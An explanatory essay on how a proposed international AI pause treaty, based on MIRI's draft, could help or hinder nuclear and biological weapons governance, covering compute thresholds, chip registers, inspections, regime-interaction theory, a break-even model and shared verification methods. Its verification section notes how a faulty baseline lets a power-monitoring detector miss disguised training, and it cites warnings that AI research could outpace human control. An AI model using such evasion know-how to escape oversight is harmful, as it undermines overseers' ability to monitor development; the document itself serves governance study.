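# How an international AI pause treaty would affect nuclear and biological weapons governance

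## The three regimes and the question between them

An international AI pause treaty is a proposed agreement under which governments would halt or cap the development of the most advanced artificial intelligence and let one another check that they had done so. It would join two older regimes for technologies that can kill on a very large scale. Nuclear technology has treaties, inspectors and an international agency that dates from 1957. A treaty banning biological weapons has been in force since 1975, but it has no inspectors. Like these regimes, a pause treaty would need diplomats, technical experts, money and the attention of heads of government, so it would probably affect the older two. Such effects, whether helpful or harmful, are called spillover.

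### What an AI pause would involve

An AI pause regime is an international agreement that halts or caps frontier AI development, together with the bodies and inspections that check compliance. None exists. The fullest published design is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. The paper sets out a treaty article by article and discusses the precedents for each. The treaty aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, until people know how to build it safely. Scher and colleagues think that could take decades.

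Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of calculations that adjust its internal settings, and in recent years more calculations have generally produced more capable models. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly. But nobody can say with confidence, before training, what a new model will be able to do, so they fall back on counting the calculations. A limit of this kind is a compute threshold. The draft has several:

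- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Nobody may put more than 10^23 operations of further training into a model that predates the treaty.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, a developer must report the run in advance and open its code and data to review. Training starts only when American and Chinese inspectors, physically present at the site, have approved it in writing.
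- Below 10^22 operations, developers need no permission.

The ceiling would hold new training below the frontier, to leave a margin for better algorithms. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold every year. If that trend continued, it would eventually make any fixed ceiling useless, so the draft also restricts research into better training methods and better chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a later paper on how to police such a ban, treats these research limits as filling a gap that chip controls leave.

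Chips are easier to count than operations inside somebody else's data centre. The draft's unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100, and every cluster above 16 of these must sit in a facility that its government has declared. The threshold is based on how long a cluster of that size would take to reach the draft's limits on operations. One H100 performs roughly 2 × 10^15 operations a second at 8-bit precision, so 16 of them at half of full speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16. At that rate, an undeclared but legal cluster would reach the monitoring line of 10^22 in about a week and the ban at 10^24 in about two years. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the threshold. The draft acknowledges that clusters this small would be hard to find. It expects the search to become quite difficult below 100 chips, whereas a site with 100,000 is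 easy to spot.

All this would take a lot of routine work. Each country would have to submit a register of its clusters, with locations, quantities and serial numbers, within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, and then update it at least every 90 days. It would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Inspectors would monitor chip factories, and would continuously monitor declared data centres with cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of the declared workloads. Others would interview researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, which they think is few enough for governments to keep track of a large share of them.

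Two bodies would run the system. The Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and could act only when both agreed. A Coalition Technical Body, under a Director-General appointed by the Council, would do the daily work through seven divisions, including chip tracking, research controls and intelligence handling. Council members would fund the regular budget, so the United States and China would initially pay for all of it. Each would also run its own checks using its satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, known in treaties as national technical means. If the Council agreed that a site looked suspicious, the host country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in, with a limit of 20 such inspections per country per year. Military data centres could get less intrusive treatment, known as managed access, which lets inspectors answer the agreed question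 while the host protects unrelated secrets. The draft provides for sanctions against violators and, beyond those, more forceful measures.

Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and write that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist. They also propose a slower route that starts with transparency measures. But speed may matter. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading power and a follower, and finds that cooperation holds only while the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs no more than either side gains from cooperating. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a cheater can reach the frozen frontier faster and leave the other side less time to respond. In Gan's worked example, cooperation lasts through month 18.9. That figure depends on the example's assumptions, but the mechanism suggests that a pause would need more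 inspection the longer it lasted.

The clearest call for something like this has come from inside the AI industry. In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its website listed 1,171 signatories at one count, and the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, later counted more than 1,300. They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The signatories warned that AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance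 tools for slowing development.

*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the workers did not ask anyone to slow down at once. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted only the option of a pause. Their statement contains no threshold, inspectorate or treaty, and the Center for American Progress noted that it leaves the mechanisms for pacing undefined. *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White) reports that Amodei went further in September by urging companies to slow the pace, and that other major developers backed the call. Those were promises by companies, but governments have been talking too. All 193 members of the United Nations met in Geneva in mid-2026 for a first Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals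 a widening US-China divide*, 2026), and the US and China have a separate dialogue on AI. None of this has produced a pause treaty.

### Nuclear governance: two systems

Proposals for AI treaties borrow heavily from nuclear verification. Panda and McKeon (2026), who both come from nuclear policy, distinguish two kinds of it in *Trust, but P(verify)* and complain that AI writers conflate them.

One kind works inside states. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian, through inspections and accounting known as safeguards. A government declares its nuclear material, and inspectors measure, seal and film it and compare what they find with the declaration. They aim to detect in good time if anyone diverts a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, which the agency sets at 8 kilograms for plutonium. Scher and colleagues, who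 want to copy much of this system for chips, report that it covers more than 700 declared facilities and uses over 1,400 surveillance cameras, about 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals. Since 1997 the agency has also had a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, under which inspectors can look for undeclared material.

The legal basis for most of these inspections is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, which has 191 parties. Five of them (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) may keep nuclear weapons for the time being, and have promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The rest accept safeguards and have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left and built a bomb.

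In arms control, two or more governments agree to limit their weapons or tests, and each checks whether the others comply. Verification methods vary by treaty. Panda and McKeon place the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles at the intrusive end, since inspectors could watch the gates of former missile plants for thirteen years. The nuclear test ban is at the other end and relies on a remote network of monitoring stations. The American-Russian treaties left the checking to the two parties and had no equivalent of the IAEA, so much of the expertise is in national governments and laboratories.

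A pause regime on the MIRI model would have to monitor companies and researchers inside each country, much as the IAEA monitors power stations, and also convince each of two rival powers that the other is complying. It would therefore need the kinds of people and equipment that both nuclear systems use.

Both systems were in poor shape at the start of 2026, and the one between states then got worse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. Inspections stopped in 2020 and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, but the limits formally remained until the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast recorded that week, mention a reported informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Six months later, the Russian newspaper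 Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that no talks were under way. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, but Washington had refused because it wanted a better agreement that included China. China has little reason to accept a cap because it has far fewer warheads, just over 600 compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

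The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. It was the first meeting of its kind, but their joint statement set out no steps towards limits on arsenals (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026).

The NPT has a different problem, which is that its parties can no longer agree on what the treaty requires of them next. They meet about every five years to review it, and the 2026 conference ended on 22 May, after four weeks, without an agreed document. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) notes that three reviews in a row had never failed before. The conference president had cut the draft to eight pages covering only the treaty's most basic principles, but it still failed, apparently because the United States insisted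 on references to Iran's nuclear programme (Arms Control Association, *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome*, 2026). The failure has no legal effect, so the NPT stays in force and the IAEA keeps its right to inspect.

### Biological weapons and the rules around them

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975, and nearly every state has joined. Members may not develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins for which they have no peaceful justification. The prohibition therefore depends on purpose: a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to make a warhead, even if the strain and equipment are identical.

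That makes inspection difficult, and the BWC has no inspection system. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. Members are supposed to exchange yearly reports on their laboratories and outbreaks, but many do not. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then ran a very large secret weapons programme, which Russia acknowledged in 1992. Negotiators worked from 1995 to 2001 on a protocol that would have added inspections. The United States rejected their text, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets. A Working Group has been looking at compliance again since the 2022 review conference.

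The convention also lacks an agency like the IAEA. Its secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit in Geneva, started with three staff after the 2006 review conference, and the 2022 conference added a fourth post. The IAEA has thousands of staff.

Most of the daily protection against biological catastrophe comes from outside the BWC. Biosecurity governance means the BWC together with the national and international rules on laboratories, dangerous pathogens, DNA synthesis and outbreak response, and no single body oversees all of it. The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations require countries to detect and report serious outbreaks. Security Council Resolution 1540, from 2004, requires every state to keep biological, chemical and nuclear weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. National authorities license work with the worst pathogens. Companies that synthesize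 DNA for customers screen orders for dangerous sequences, in many countries voluntarily.

The BWC has no inspectors for a pause regime to hire away. Any competition would be for a small number of diplomats and scientific advisers, and for the attention of their ministers.

### A question about influence, and two answers

Most of the large literature on AI and nuclear weapons is about what AI governance can learn from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works of this kind. Some study the failed Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. Others consider whether AI needs its own IAEA. Hatz included a work only if its main aim was insight into AI, so the review excludes effects on the nuclear institutions themselves.

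Spillover runs the other way, from an AI treaty to the existing weapons regimes. Whether data-centre inspectors could use IAEA-style seals is a question about lessons, while spillover concerns whether the IAEA would lose inspectors to the new regime and have to replace them. This could be a problem even if the nuclear analogy is a poor guide to AI, since both regimes would draw on the same governments. No pause treaty exists, so nobody can observe the effect directly. The evidence has to come from earlier treaties and the diplomacy of 2026, and any conclusion that goes beyond them rests on reasoning alone.

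The case for optimism starts from the deadlock in nuclear diplomacy. Perry World House (2026), a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that Cold War arms control can be adapted for three nuclear peers, but suggests that nuclear risk reduction might "piggyback" on the momentum for cooperation that worry about AI has created. It is discussing agreements about AI in nuclear and military settings rather than a halt to frontier training, so applying its argument to a pause is an inference, though a plausible one. Washington and Beijing last held a meeting on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and under a pause their officials would work in the same organisation every day. The pause would also fund new ways to inspect a sensitive site without exposing its secrets, and train people to use them. It might help the BWC as well. If inspectors could police a technology that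 private firms own and that has many innocent uses, the old case against biological inspections would look weaker. All these gains depend on the pause regime working reasonably well.

The pessimistic answer is that governments have limited diplomatic capital, meaning negotiators' time, leaders' attention, favours owed by other countries and support at home, and a pause treaty would use a great deal of it. Better sensors would not make up for the loss because, as Panda and McKeon argue, the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political all along. The Shenzhen statement covered UN reform, oil production and the International Criminal Court as well as nuclear risk, and a dispute over Iran was apparently enough to block agreement on eight pages about the NPT. If governments add a treaty that reaches into every large data centre, something else on the agenda may have to wait. Another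 danger is issue linkage, which means making agreement on one subject depend on agreement on another. A government that wanted the pause less than its rival did could hold out for concessions on missiles or warheads, and a deadlock on either subject would then block both. This argument rests mostly on reasoning so far, and it would be much weaker if a successful pause negotiation increased diplomatic capital by persuading leaders and voters that such agreements are worth having.

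## How one treaty regime can strengthen or weaken another

Political scientists have studied effects like these since the 1950s, first among European Community institutions and later among environmental treaties. They have studied weapons treaties much less, so applying their findings to an AI pause takes some extrapolation.

### Spillover in European integration

The idea of spillover comes from the political scientist Ernst Haas. His 1958 book *The Uniting of Europe* studied the early years of the European Coal and Steel Community, in which six countries had put two industries under a common authority. Haas noticed that officials kept having to harmonise other policies to make the scheme work, even when they had no commitment to a united Europe. Interest groups also began to look to the new institutions for what they wanted, and so came to favour giving those institutions more to do. *The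 Uniting of Europe and the Foundation of EU Studies* (Rosamond, 2005) quotes a tighter definition by Leon Lindberg, another theorist of integration, in which governments act to reach a goal, find they can secure it only by acting further, and so create a need for still more action.

The MIRI draft treaty follows this logic, since its limit on training would not work without further limits on research and chips. But these limits all concern AI. Lindberg's mechanism would reach nuclear weapons only if the pause could not work without some nuclear measure. The most likely place for that need to arise is probably a weapons laboratory with a large computing centre, because inspectors could not verify a country's total stock of AI chips if such sites were off limits. The two governments might then need a special rule for nuclear facilities, but it is hard to see how that rule would lead them to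 limit warheads.

Haas and Lindberg at first thought spillover, once started, would continue and could not be reversed. Then in the mid-1960s the French president, Charles de Gaulle, pushed the Community back towards bargaining between national governments. Stanley Hoffmann argued in 1966 that integration might advance through technical matters ("low" politics) but would stop where governments believe vital national interests are at stake ("high" politics). Roger Hansen added that Haas had neglected pressures from outside Europe. Joseph Nye thought Haas had found something real but peculiar to Europe.

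Haas accepted much of this criticism. Haas (1961) had already asked, in *International Integration*, whether the European method could work in Cairo or Bangkok, or at the United Nations. He and Philippe Schmitter then looked for the background conditions that spillover needs. Rosamond quotes Haas's later summary of these conditions, which include industrial economies, strong interest groups and parties, and leaders who compete under constitutional democracy. Latin America largely lacked them, and Haas counted the failure of integration there as a successful prediction.

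An AI pause would lack most of them too. Its two main parties would be rivals, and one is not a democracy. Haas also thought that governments would get beyond the lowest common denominator only if they delegated some authority to a body with an expansive mission, whereas the MIRI draft's Executive Council could not act unless both Washington and Beijing agreed. And frontier AI and nuclear weapons are both matters of high politics. So the theory gives little reason to expect a pause to lead to arms control on its own, but this does not prove that it could not. Ruggie, Katzenstein and colleagues (2005) point out in *Transformations in World Politics* that none of the major realists of the 1950s, who saw world politics as a contest for power, believed that European unification could succeed.

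Part of the difficulty is that writers have applied the word "spillover" to several different phenomena, as Niemann and Schmitter (2009) complain. Haas used it to mean that cooperation expands. *Coupling or decoupling?* (van der Putten, van der Meer and colleagues, 2018), a report from the Clingendael Institute in the Netherlands, also uses it for harm.

### Four routes from one institution to another

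The political scientists Thomas Gehring and Sebastian Oberthür have worked out in more detail how one institution influences another. They break a complicated situation into pairs, each with a source institution and a target institution, and look for the causal path from the source to the target. In *Interplay* (2008), they describe four such paths, which they believe cover all the possibilities.

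The first way one regime can affect another is by providing ideas to copy. When negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change were deciding how to deal with countries that broke its rules, they drew on the system already used under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. This can happen between any two institutions, even if they have no members or subject in common. It usually helps the institution that borrows the idea, because its members adopt a model only if they find it useful. An AI pause could help the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) if data-centre inspectors developed a form of managed access that biologists thought worth copying.

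A government's commitments under one treaty also change what it can agree to in another. Members of the World Trade Organization have promised not to discriminate against imported goods, which makes it harder for them to write trade sanctions into environmental treaties. For this to happen, the two institutions must have some members in common and their subjects must overlap. If China accepted inspections of data centres at 24 hours' notice under the pause, its diplomats would find it harder to argue that short-notice inspections of laboratories violate sovereignty. A weak rule would carry over as well. If the pause exempted military sites, governments could cite the exemption whenever somebody proposed inspecting their military sites under another treaty.

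A treaty can also change behaviour in ways that affect another treaty, without any decision by the second treaty's members. The Kyoto Protocol rewarded countries for absorbing carbon, which gave them a reason to plant fast-growing trees of a single species. Such plantations can displace the varied forests that the Convention on Biological Diversity is meant to protect. An AI pause that slowed data centre construction might reduce demand for new reactors, and therefore the amount of nuclear material the IAEA has to track.

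Finally, one treaty can directly change the problem that another addresses. Gehring and Oberthür give the example of cod, which eat herring. An agreement that successfully protects cod will reduce the herring that a different agreement protects, whatever the herring agreement's members do. An AI pause would affect biological weapons governance in this way if it changed how easily someone could make a biological weapon.

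Whether one institution helps or hinders another depends largely on their objectives. If they share an objective and differ only in their members or tools, Gehring and Oberthür expect them to reinforce each other. For example, several regional groups of states banned trade in hazardous waste before states could agree on a global ban, and the regional bans then shaped the global Basel Convention. Institutions with different objectives tend to obstruct each other.

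The evidence for this comes from *Institutional Interaction in Global Environmental Governance* (Oberthür and Gehring 2006), which traced 163 cases in which one of eleven international regimes and European Union directives affected, or was affected by, another institution. About half the cases worked through behaviour and about 40% through commitments, while the transfer of ideas was comparatively rare. The study left out effects that run through the problems the institutions address, because the causal chains were too long to follow. Only about a quarter of the cases were clearly disruptive. This contradicted most earlier research, which had concentrated on conflicts, probably because they attract attention.

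In Oberthür and Gehring's sample, more than 80% of the cases were helpful where both institutions dealt with the environment, but most were harmful where one belonged to another policy field, such as trade. An AI pause treaty does not fit clearly into either group. It shares with the NPT and the BWC the aim of preventing mass death, which suggests that the treaties would support each other. But it would also regulate a large commercial industry and involve technology ministries and chip companies that have no stake in the older treaties, and Oberthür and Gehring suggest that institutions in different fields conflict because their aims and constituencies differ. They also expect deliberate disruption, which was rare in their sample, to be more common in competitive fields such as security. They warn that the sample is not statistically representative and do not claim that its results apply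 outside environmental policy.

In the same study, governments responded collectively to most of the disruptive cases but to only about a fifth of the helpful ones. In the other helpful cases, they accepted the benefits but did nothing to increase them. If the same happened with AI, new inspection methods developed under the pause treaty might not be used elsewhere until someone adapted them for the nuclear regime in Vienna or the biological weapons regime in Geneva.

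Competition for people and attention fits awkwardly into the four-route model. It could be classed as a behavioural effect, since governments would be moving staff from one treaty to another, but the model assumes that influence comes from rules the source institution has already adopted or knowledge it has already produced. A pause negotiation would take up diplomats' time from its first day, years before any rule existed, and would do so even if it failed.

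### Overlapping regimes and treaty congestion

Studying institutions in pairs is not enough when more than two overlap. *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, by Raustiala and Victor, introduced the term "regime complex" in 2004 for a set of "partially overlapping and nonhierarchical regimes". No higher authority settles contradictions between these regimes, and negotiators rarely coordinate their rules closely. Governments can exploit this by taking an issue to whichever body suits them, a practice known as forum shopping. Opponents of whaling, for instance, can use the treaty on trade in endangered species as well as the International Whaling Commission. A government can also deliberately create an inconsistency to put pressure on a rule it dislikes.

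Biosecurity is already governed by a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with no single body in charge. A pause regime with powers over AI models that can help design pathogens would become one of those institutions. A government that opposed biological inspections could then say that the AI body was dealing with the matter. The pause regime would overlap less with nuclear governance, because tracking chips is a separate task from tracking plutonium.

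A regime complex, or loosely coupled set of regimes, can have advantages over a single authority. Victor and Keohane (2010), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, describe climate policy as one. They think efforts to build a comprehensive regime are unlikely to succeed, and favour narrower institutions. In a discussion paper on the same subject, Keohane and Victor argue that loose arrangements may be more flexible and adaptable, though they still have to be coherent, effective and accountable. On this view, a separate AI regime would be safer for the NPT than a single treaty on all dangerous technologies, because a quarrel in one forum need not stop work in the others. But separate treaties duplicate work, since each has its own secretariat, meetings, reports and scientific advisers.

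The lawyer Edith Brown Weiss called that burden "treaty congestion" in 1993. According to a count cited by Oberthür and Gehring, states had concluded about one environmental agreement a year until the 1970s and about five a year from the 1980s. Brown Weiss saw this growth as a success, but one that overburdened governments. Negotiators of the 1992 climate convention met for six two-week sessions in less than sixteen months, while more than half a dozen other environmental negotiations were under way. Small countries complained that they could not staff them all. Once the treaties were in force, each secretariat made its own demands on the same national ministries, and even rich states with experienced bureaucracies showed signs of strain. Hurried negotiators also copied wording from earlier treaties because their governments had already approved it, whether or not it suited the new problem.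 Borrowing from another treaty therefore helps less reliably than the Montreal and Kyoto example suggests.

The MIRI draft's register of AI clusters would add about four reports a year, while many BWC members do not submit even one. A country with no large clusters would have almost nothing to declare, so the extra work would fall mainly on richer states, which also supply many of the experts the older treaties rely on.

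### Is the capacity to govern general?

The most ambitious argument for optimism treats the world's ability to govern dangerous technology as a single capacity that any good treaty would increase. Its best-known source is *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons could have been a black ball if anyone had been able to make them from ordinary materials, and nobody knew in advance that this was impossible.

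Bostrom hypothesises that at some level of technology devastation becomes almost certain unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have limited ability to stop individuals before they act, the world has limited ability to solve problems that need global cooperation, and people's motives vary so widely that a few will always want to do terrible harm. Changing human motives looks hopeless, and halting all risky invention nearly so. A general ability to cope with technologies that could cause such devastation would therefore need much stronger preventive policing and global governance. Both take a long time to build, so there is a case for starting before such a technology appears. An AI pause would then have some value for nuclear and biological safety even if AI itself proved harmless, because the institutions would already exist.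 Bostrom recognises that such powers could also serve a tyranny.

The argument holds only if capacity built to govern one technology also works for others, and Bostrom's categories give some reason to doubt this. He distinguishes technologies that let a small group cause mass destruction, which call for policing, from those that tempt powerful states to strike first, which call for cooperation among governments. An engineered pandemic belongs mostly in the first category and a nuclear arms race in the second. A pause on the MIRI model would build some capacity for both policing and cooperation, but the policing would target data centres, whose heavy electricity use is a signal with no equivalent in biology laboratories.

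Experience with nuclear inspections did not lead to inspections under the BWC. The IAEA had existed for fifteen years when the BWC opened for signature, and for more than four decades when negotiations on biological inspections collapsed in 2001. A large part of the reason was that germs also have peaceful uses, but this supports the sceptical view that experience with one treaty helps little with another, because general experience of inspection could not remove that obstacle. Resolution 1540 is evidence for the other side, since it covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons together. The Security Council's power to make binding rules does seem to extend across different kinds of weapons, provided that the five permanent members agree.

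Van der Putten and colleagues looked for spillover between security regimes by interviewing 14 officials and experts from Western Europe, the United States and Russia. One of their cases was the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which non-nuclear states negotiated against fierce opposition from the nuclear powers. Diplomats from Austria, Ireland and Mexico pressed so hard for it that they annoyed colleagues from other countries, and American lobbying against it left bitterness among its supporters. The researchers looked for signs that this bad feeling had spread to disputes over borders, but their interviewees generally said it had not. Arms control diplomats are specialists who have little contact with colleagues in other fields, and professionals know that an opponent on one issue may later be useful on another. The second case, counter-terrorism and organised crime, led to much the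 same conclusion.

This evidence undermines both the hopes and the fears, because if specialists rarely meet, neither trust between AI negotiators nor a dispute over chips will affect the BWC much. But one reason the interviewees gave for the separation is that most states treat nuclear arms control as a technical subject and not a top priority. That would not hold for a treaty to halt frontier AI, which would occupy presidents. The study also found some sign that high politics affects technical work, since Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 may have damaged cooperation on non-proliferation and counter-terrorism. Fourteen interviews about a preselected set of effects cannot settle the question, as van der Putten and colleagues acknowledge. They also asked whether cooperation and tension spread, which is only part of what Bostrom's argument depends on. Still, the premise that capacity is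 general looks about half right, since high-level agreement and legal authority can serve several technologies, while inspection skill and working relationships mostly stay in the field where governments built them.

### A break-even calculation

A simple model helps to separate the effects. It is illustrative: nobody has measured these quantities. Suppose that governments put an amount of effort *E* into an older regime, counting staff, money and official attention together. The AI pause draws away an amount *d*. It also mobilises some new effort *m*, for example from young people who come into the field because of AI and then work on biosecurity. Finally, shared methods or better relations change what each unit of effort achieves by a share *s*. The older regime comes out ahead if

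(*E* − *d* + *m*)(1 + *s*) > *E*.

Rearranged, this means that *s* must exceed (*d* − *m*) / (*E* − *d* + *m*). With *E* set at 100, some values are:

| Effort lost (*d*) | New effort (*m*) | Effort remaining | Productivity must rise by more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 80 | 25% |
| 20 | 10 | 90 | about 11% |
| 20 | 20 | 100 | 0% |
| 40 | 0 | 60 | about 67% |
| 40 | 10 | 70 | about 43% |

A 20% loss of effort requires a 25% gain in effectiveness to offset it, because the gain applies only to the effort that remains. Doubling the loss more than doubles the required gain. New recruits who add ten units of effort reduce the required gain from 25% to 11%. If the added effort (*m*) is larger than the loss (*d*), the older regime gains even without better methods. The change in effectiveness (*s*) can also be negative, for instance if a dispute over AI makes inspectors less welcome everywhere.

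An AI pause treaty could affect the nuclear and biological regimes differently because they differ so much in size. The BWC's support unit has four posts. If one official left for the AI body and nobody filled the post, the other three would each have to do a third more work. An agency with 2,000 staff could lose twenty and make up for it if the rest did about 1% more. This comparison somewhat understates the risk to nuclear governance, because the experts on arms control between states work in small national teams that might lose people to a pause first. The benefits would probably be uneven too. Nuclear plants could adopt seals and cameras developed for chips with modest changes, but these would be less useful to biological inspectors, who need to establish what a laboratory intends. However, fear of AI-designed pathogens might bring more new money and people into biosecurity than into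 nuclear work, and even a modest amount would make a large difference in such a small field.

The bargain is harder because the losses come before the gains. Suppose an older regime has an output of 100 units a year and loses 20 of them each year during five years of negotiations on the pause, with nothing in return. By the end it is 100 units behind. From the sixth year it loses only 10 units a year, because running a treaty takes fewer senior diplomats than negotiating one, and new methods raise productivity by 25%. Output is now 90 × 1.25, or 112.5 units, so the regime gains 12.5 units a year and breaks even after eight more years, thirteen in total, if the pause lasts that long. In Gan's worked example, cooperation on a pause ended after less than two years. A collapse at that point would leave the older regimes with most of the losses and hardly any of the gains.

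Some of the model's omissions could reverse its result. It treats effort as interchangeable, though a warhead specialist cannot do a virologist's job. It also assumes that success rises in proportion to effort. In a body that decides by consensus, a single refusal can waste everyone else's work, as happened at the 2026 NPT review. Where talks have stopped altogether, as they have between the United States and Russia, moving negotiators to AI may do almost no harm for now. The harm would appear only if the two governments decided to resume talks and no longer had people who knew the subject. Finally, the model holds the level of danger constant. If a pause made biological attacks less likely, the world could be safer even if the BWC achieved less than before.

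## Verification methods and equipment that could be shared

Shared inspection methods are the most concrete way an AI pause could make up for drawing people away from nuclear and biological weapons governance. AI proposals borrow most of their methods from nuclear inspection, so a pause would help only if it improved those methods and the improved versions suited warheads, plutonium or germs.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the verification methods in eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven proposals include on-site inspectors, seven a register of chip locations, six satellites, four cryptographic proofs of training, and four interviews or other human sources. The table shows ratings of how much the nuclear and biological weapons regimes would benefit from progress on each method. Nobody has tried most of these transfers, so the ratings are based on reasoning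 about what each method measures.

| Method | What the inspector learns | Counting warheads | Tracking fissile material | Checking a biological laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registers | Whether the items on site match the declared list | Some help | Little | Little, since cultures multiply |
| Seals and cameras | Whether anyone opened or moved something | Much | Much | A little |
| Power and satellite monitoring | Where large sites are and how hard they run | Little | Some | Almost none |
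| Proofs of use | Whether a declared computation took place | Some, through ways of protecting secrets | Little | Little |
| Managed access | The answer to one agreed question | Much | Some | Some |
| Interviews | Whether staff accounts fit the records | Some | Some | Some |

### Registers, seals and sensors

To check a chip register, inspectors would visit a sample of sites, count the chips and compare the totals with those declared. New chips would be fairly easy to follow, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used with them. Chips already sold are harder to follow. Epoch AI, a research group cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a company, but identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total.

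Warheads, like chips, are separate objects that can be counted. A treaty that limited every warhead would need a numbered inventory for inspectors to sample, and software written to track chips might work for this. A better chip register would not reduce the error in measuring plutonium, which moves through a plant as liquid and powder. If a plant processes 800 kilograms of plutonium a year and the measurement error is 1%, then 8 kilograms, enough for one bomb, could go missing within the margin of error.

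Seals would probably transfer better. A tamper-evident seal reveals that a case has been opened but does not prevent it. Opening the case destroys a unique pattern on the seal, which inspectors compare with an earlier record. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that AI hardware should be tamper-evident, as IAEA equipment is, because absolute protection against a determined government is unrealistic. If each server holds eight chips and gets one seal, 20.2 million chips would need about 2.5 million seals, more than a hundred times the number the IAEA uses. An order of that size could pay for cheaper seals that inspectors read remotely, and the same seals could be used on warhead containers or plutonium stores. A seal on a laboratory freezer would show that nobody had opened it, but a scientist could grow the same organism from a vial kept somewhere else.

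Power monitoring can help detect large training runs because they draw a lot of electricity for a long time. Ansari rates it as ready for finding large clusters, but notes that a power reading alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as a climate simulation. Later in the year, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested monitoring at the level of a single chip. A sensor clamped to the supply cable of one Nvidia chip recorded the current while the chip did permitted work. A detector that had learned only from those recordings then flagged at least 99.9% of the intervals that contained prohibited training, including disguised training. The test covered only one chip and a small model. It also depended on an honest recording of the permitted work, since a faulty one could make the detector miss training without raising any alarm.

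The same approach might work in a declared nuclear plant, where inspectors could record normal operation and look for departures from it. Searching for undeclared plants from above is less promising. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres only above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than 600 times the MIRI draft's threshold for a declared cluster. A small centrifuge plant draws far less power than a large data centre, and a biological laboratory looks like any other building.

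Managed access has already been used in nuclear arms control. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors had to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how experts built a detector that distinguished the two by the neutrons their warheads gave off, with little disruption to the host's operations. In a data centre, the two sides might agree that inspectors will count the chips in a room, and the host could cover screens and labels during the count. Teams that did this every week would soon learn which covers raise suspicion and which questions are too broad to answer safely. Much of that experience would apply to inspections of warhead stores, and some of it to inspections of vaccine plants.

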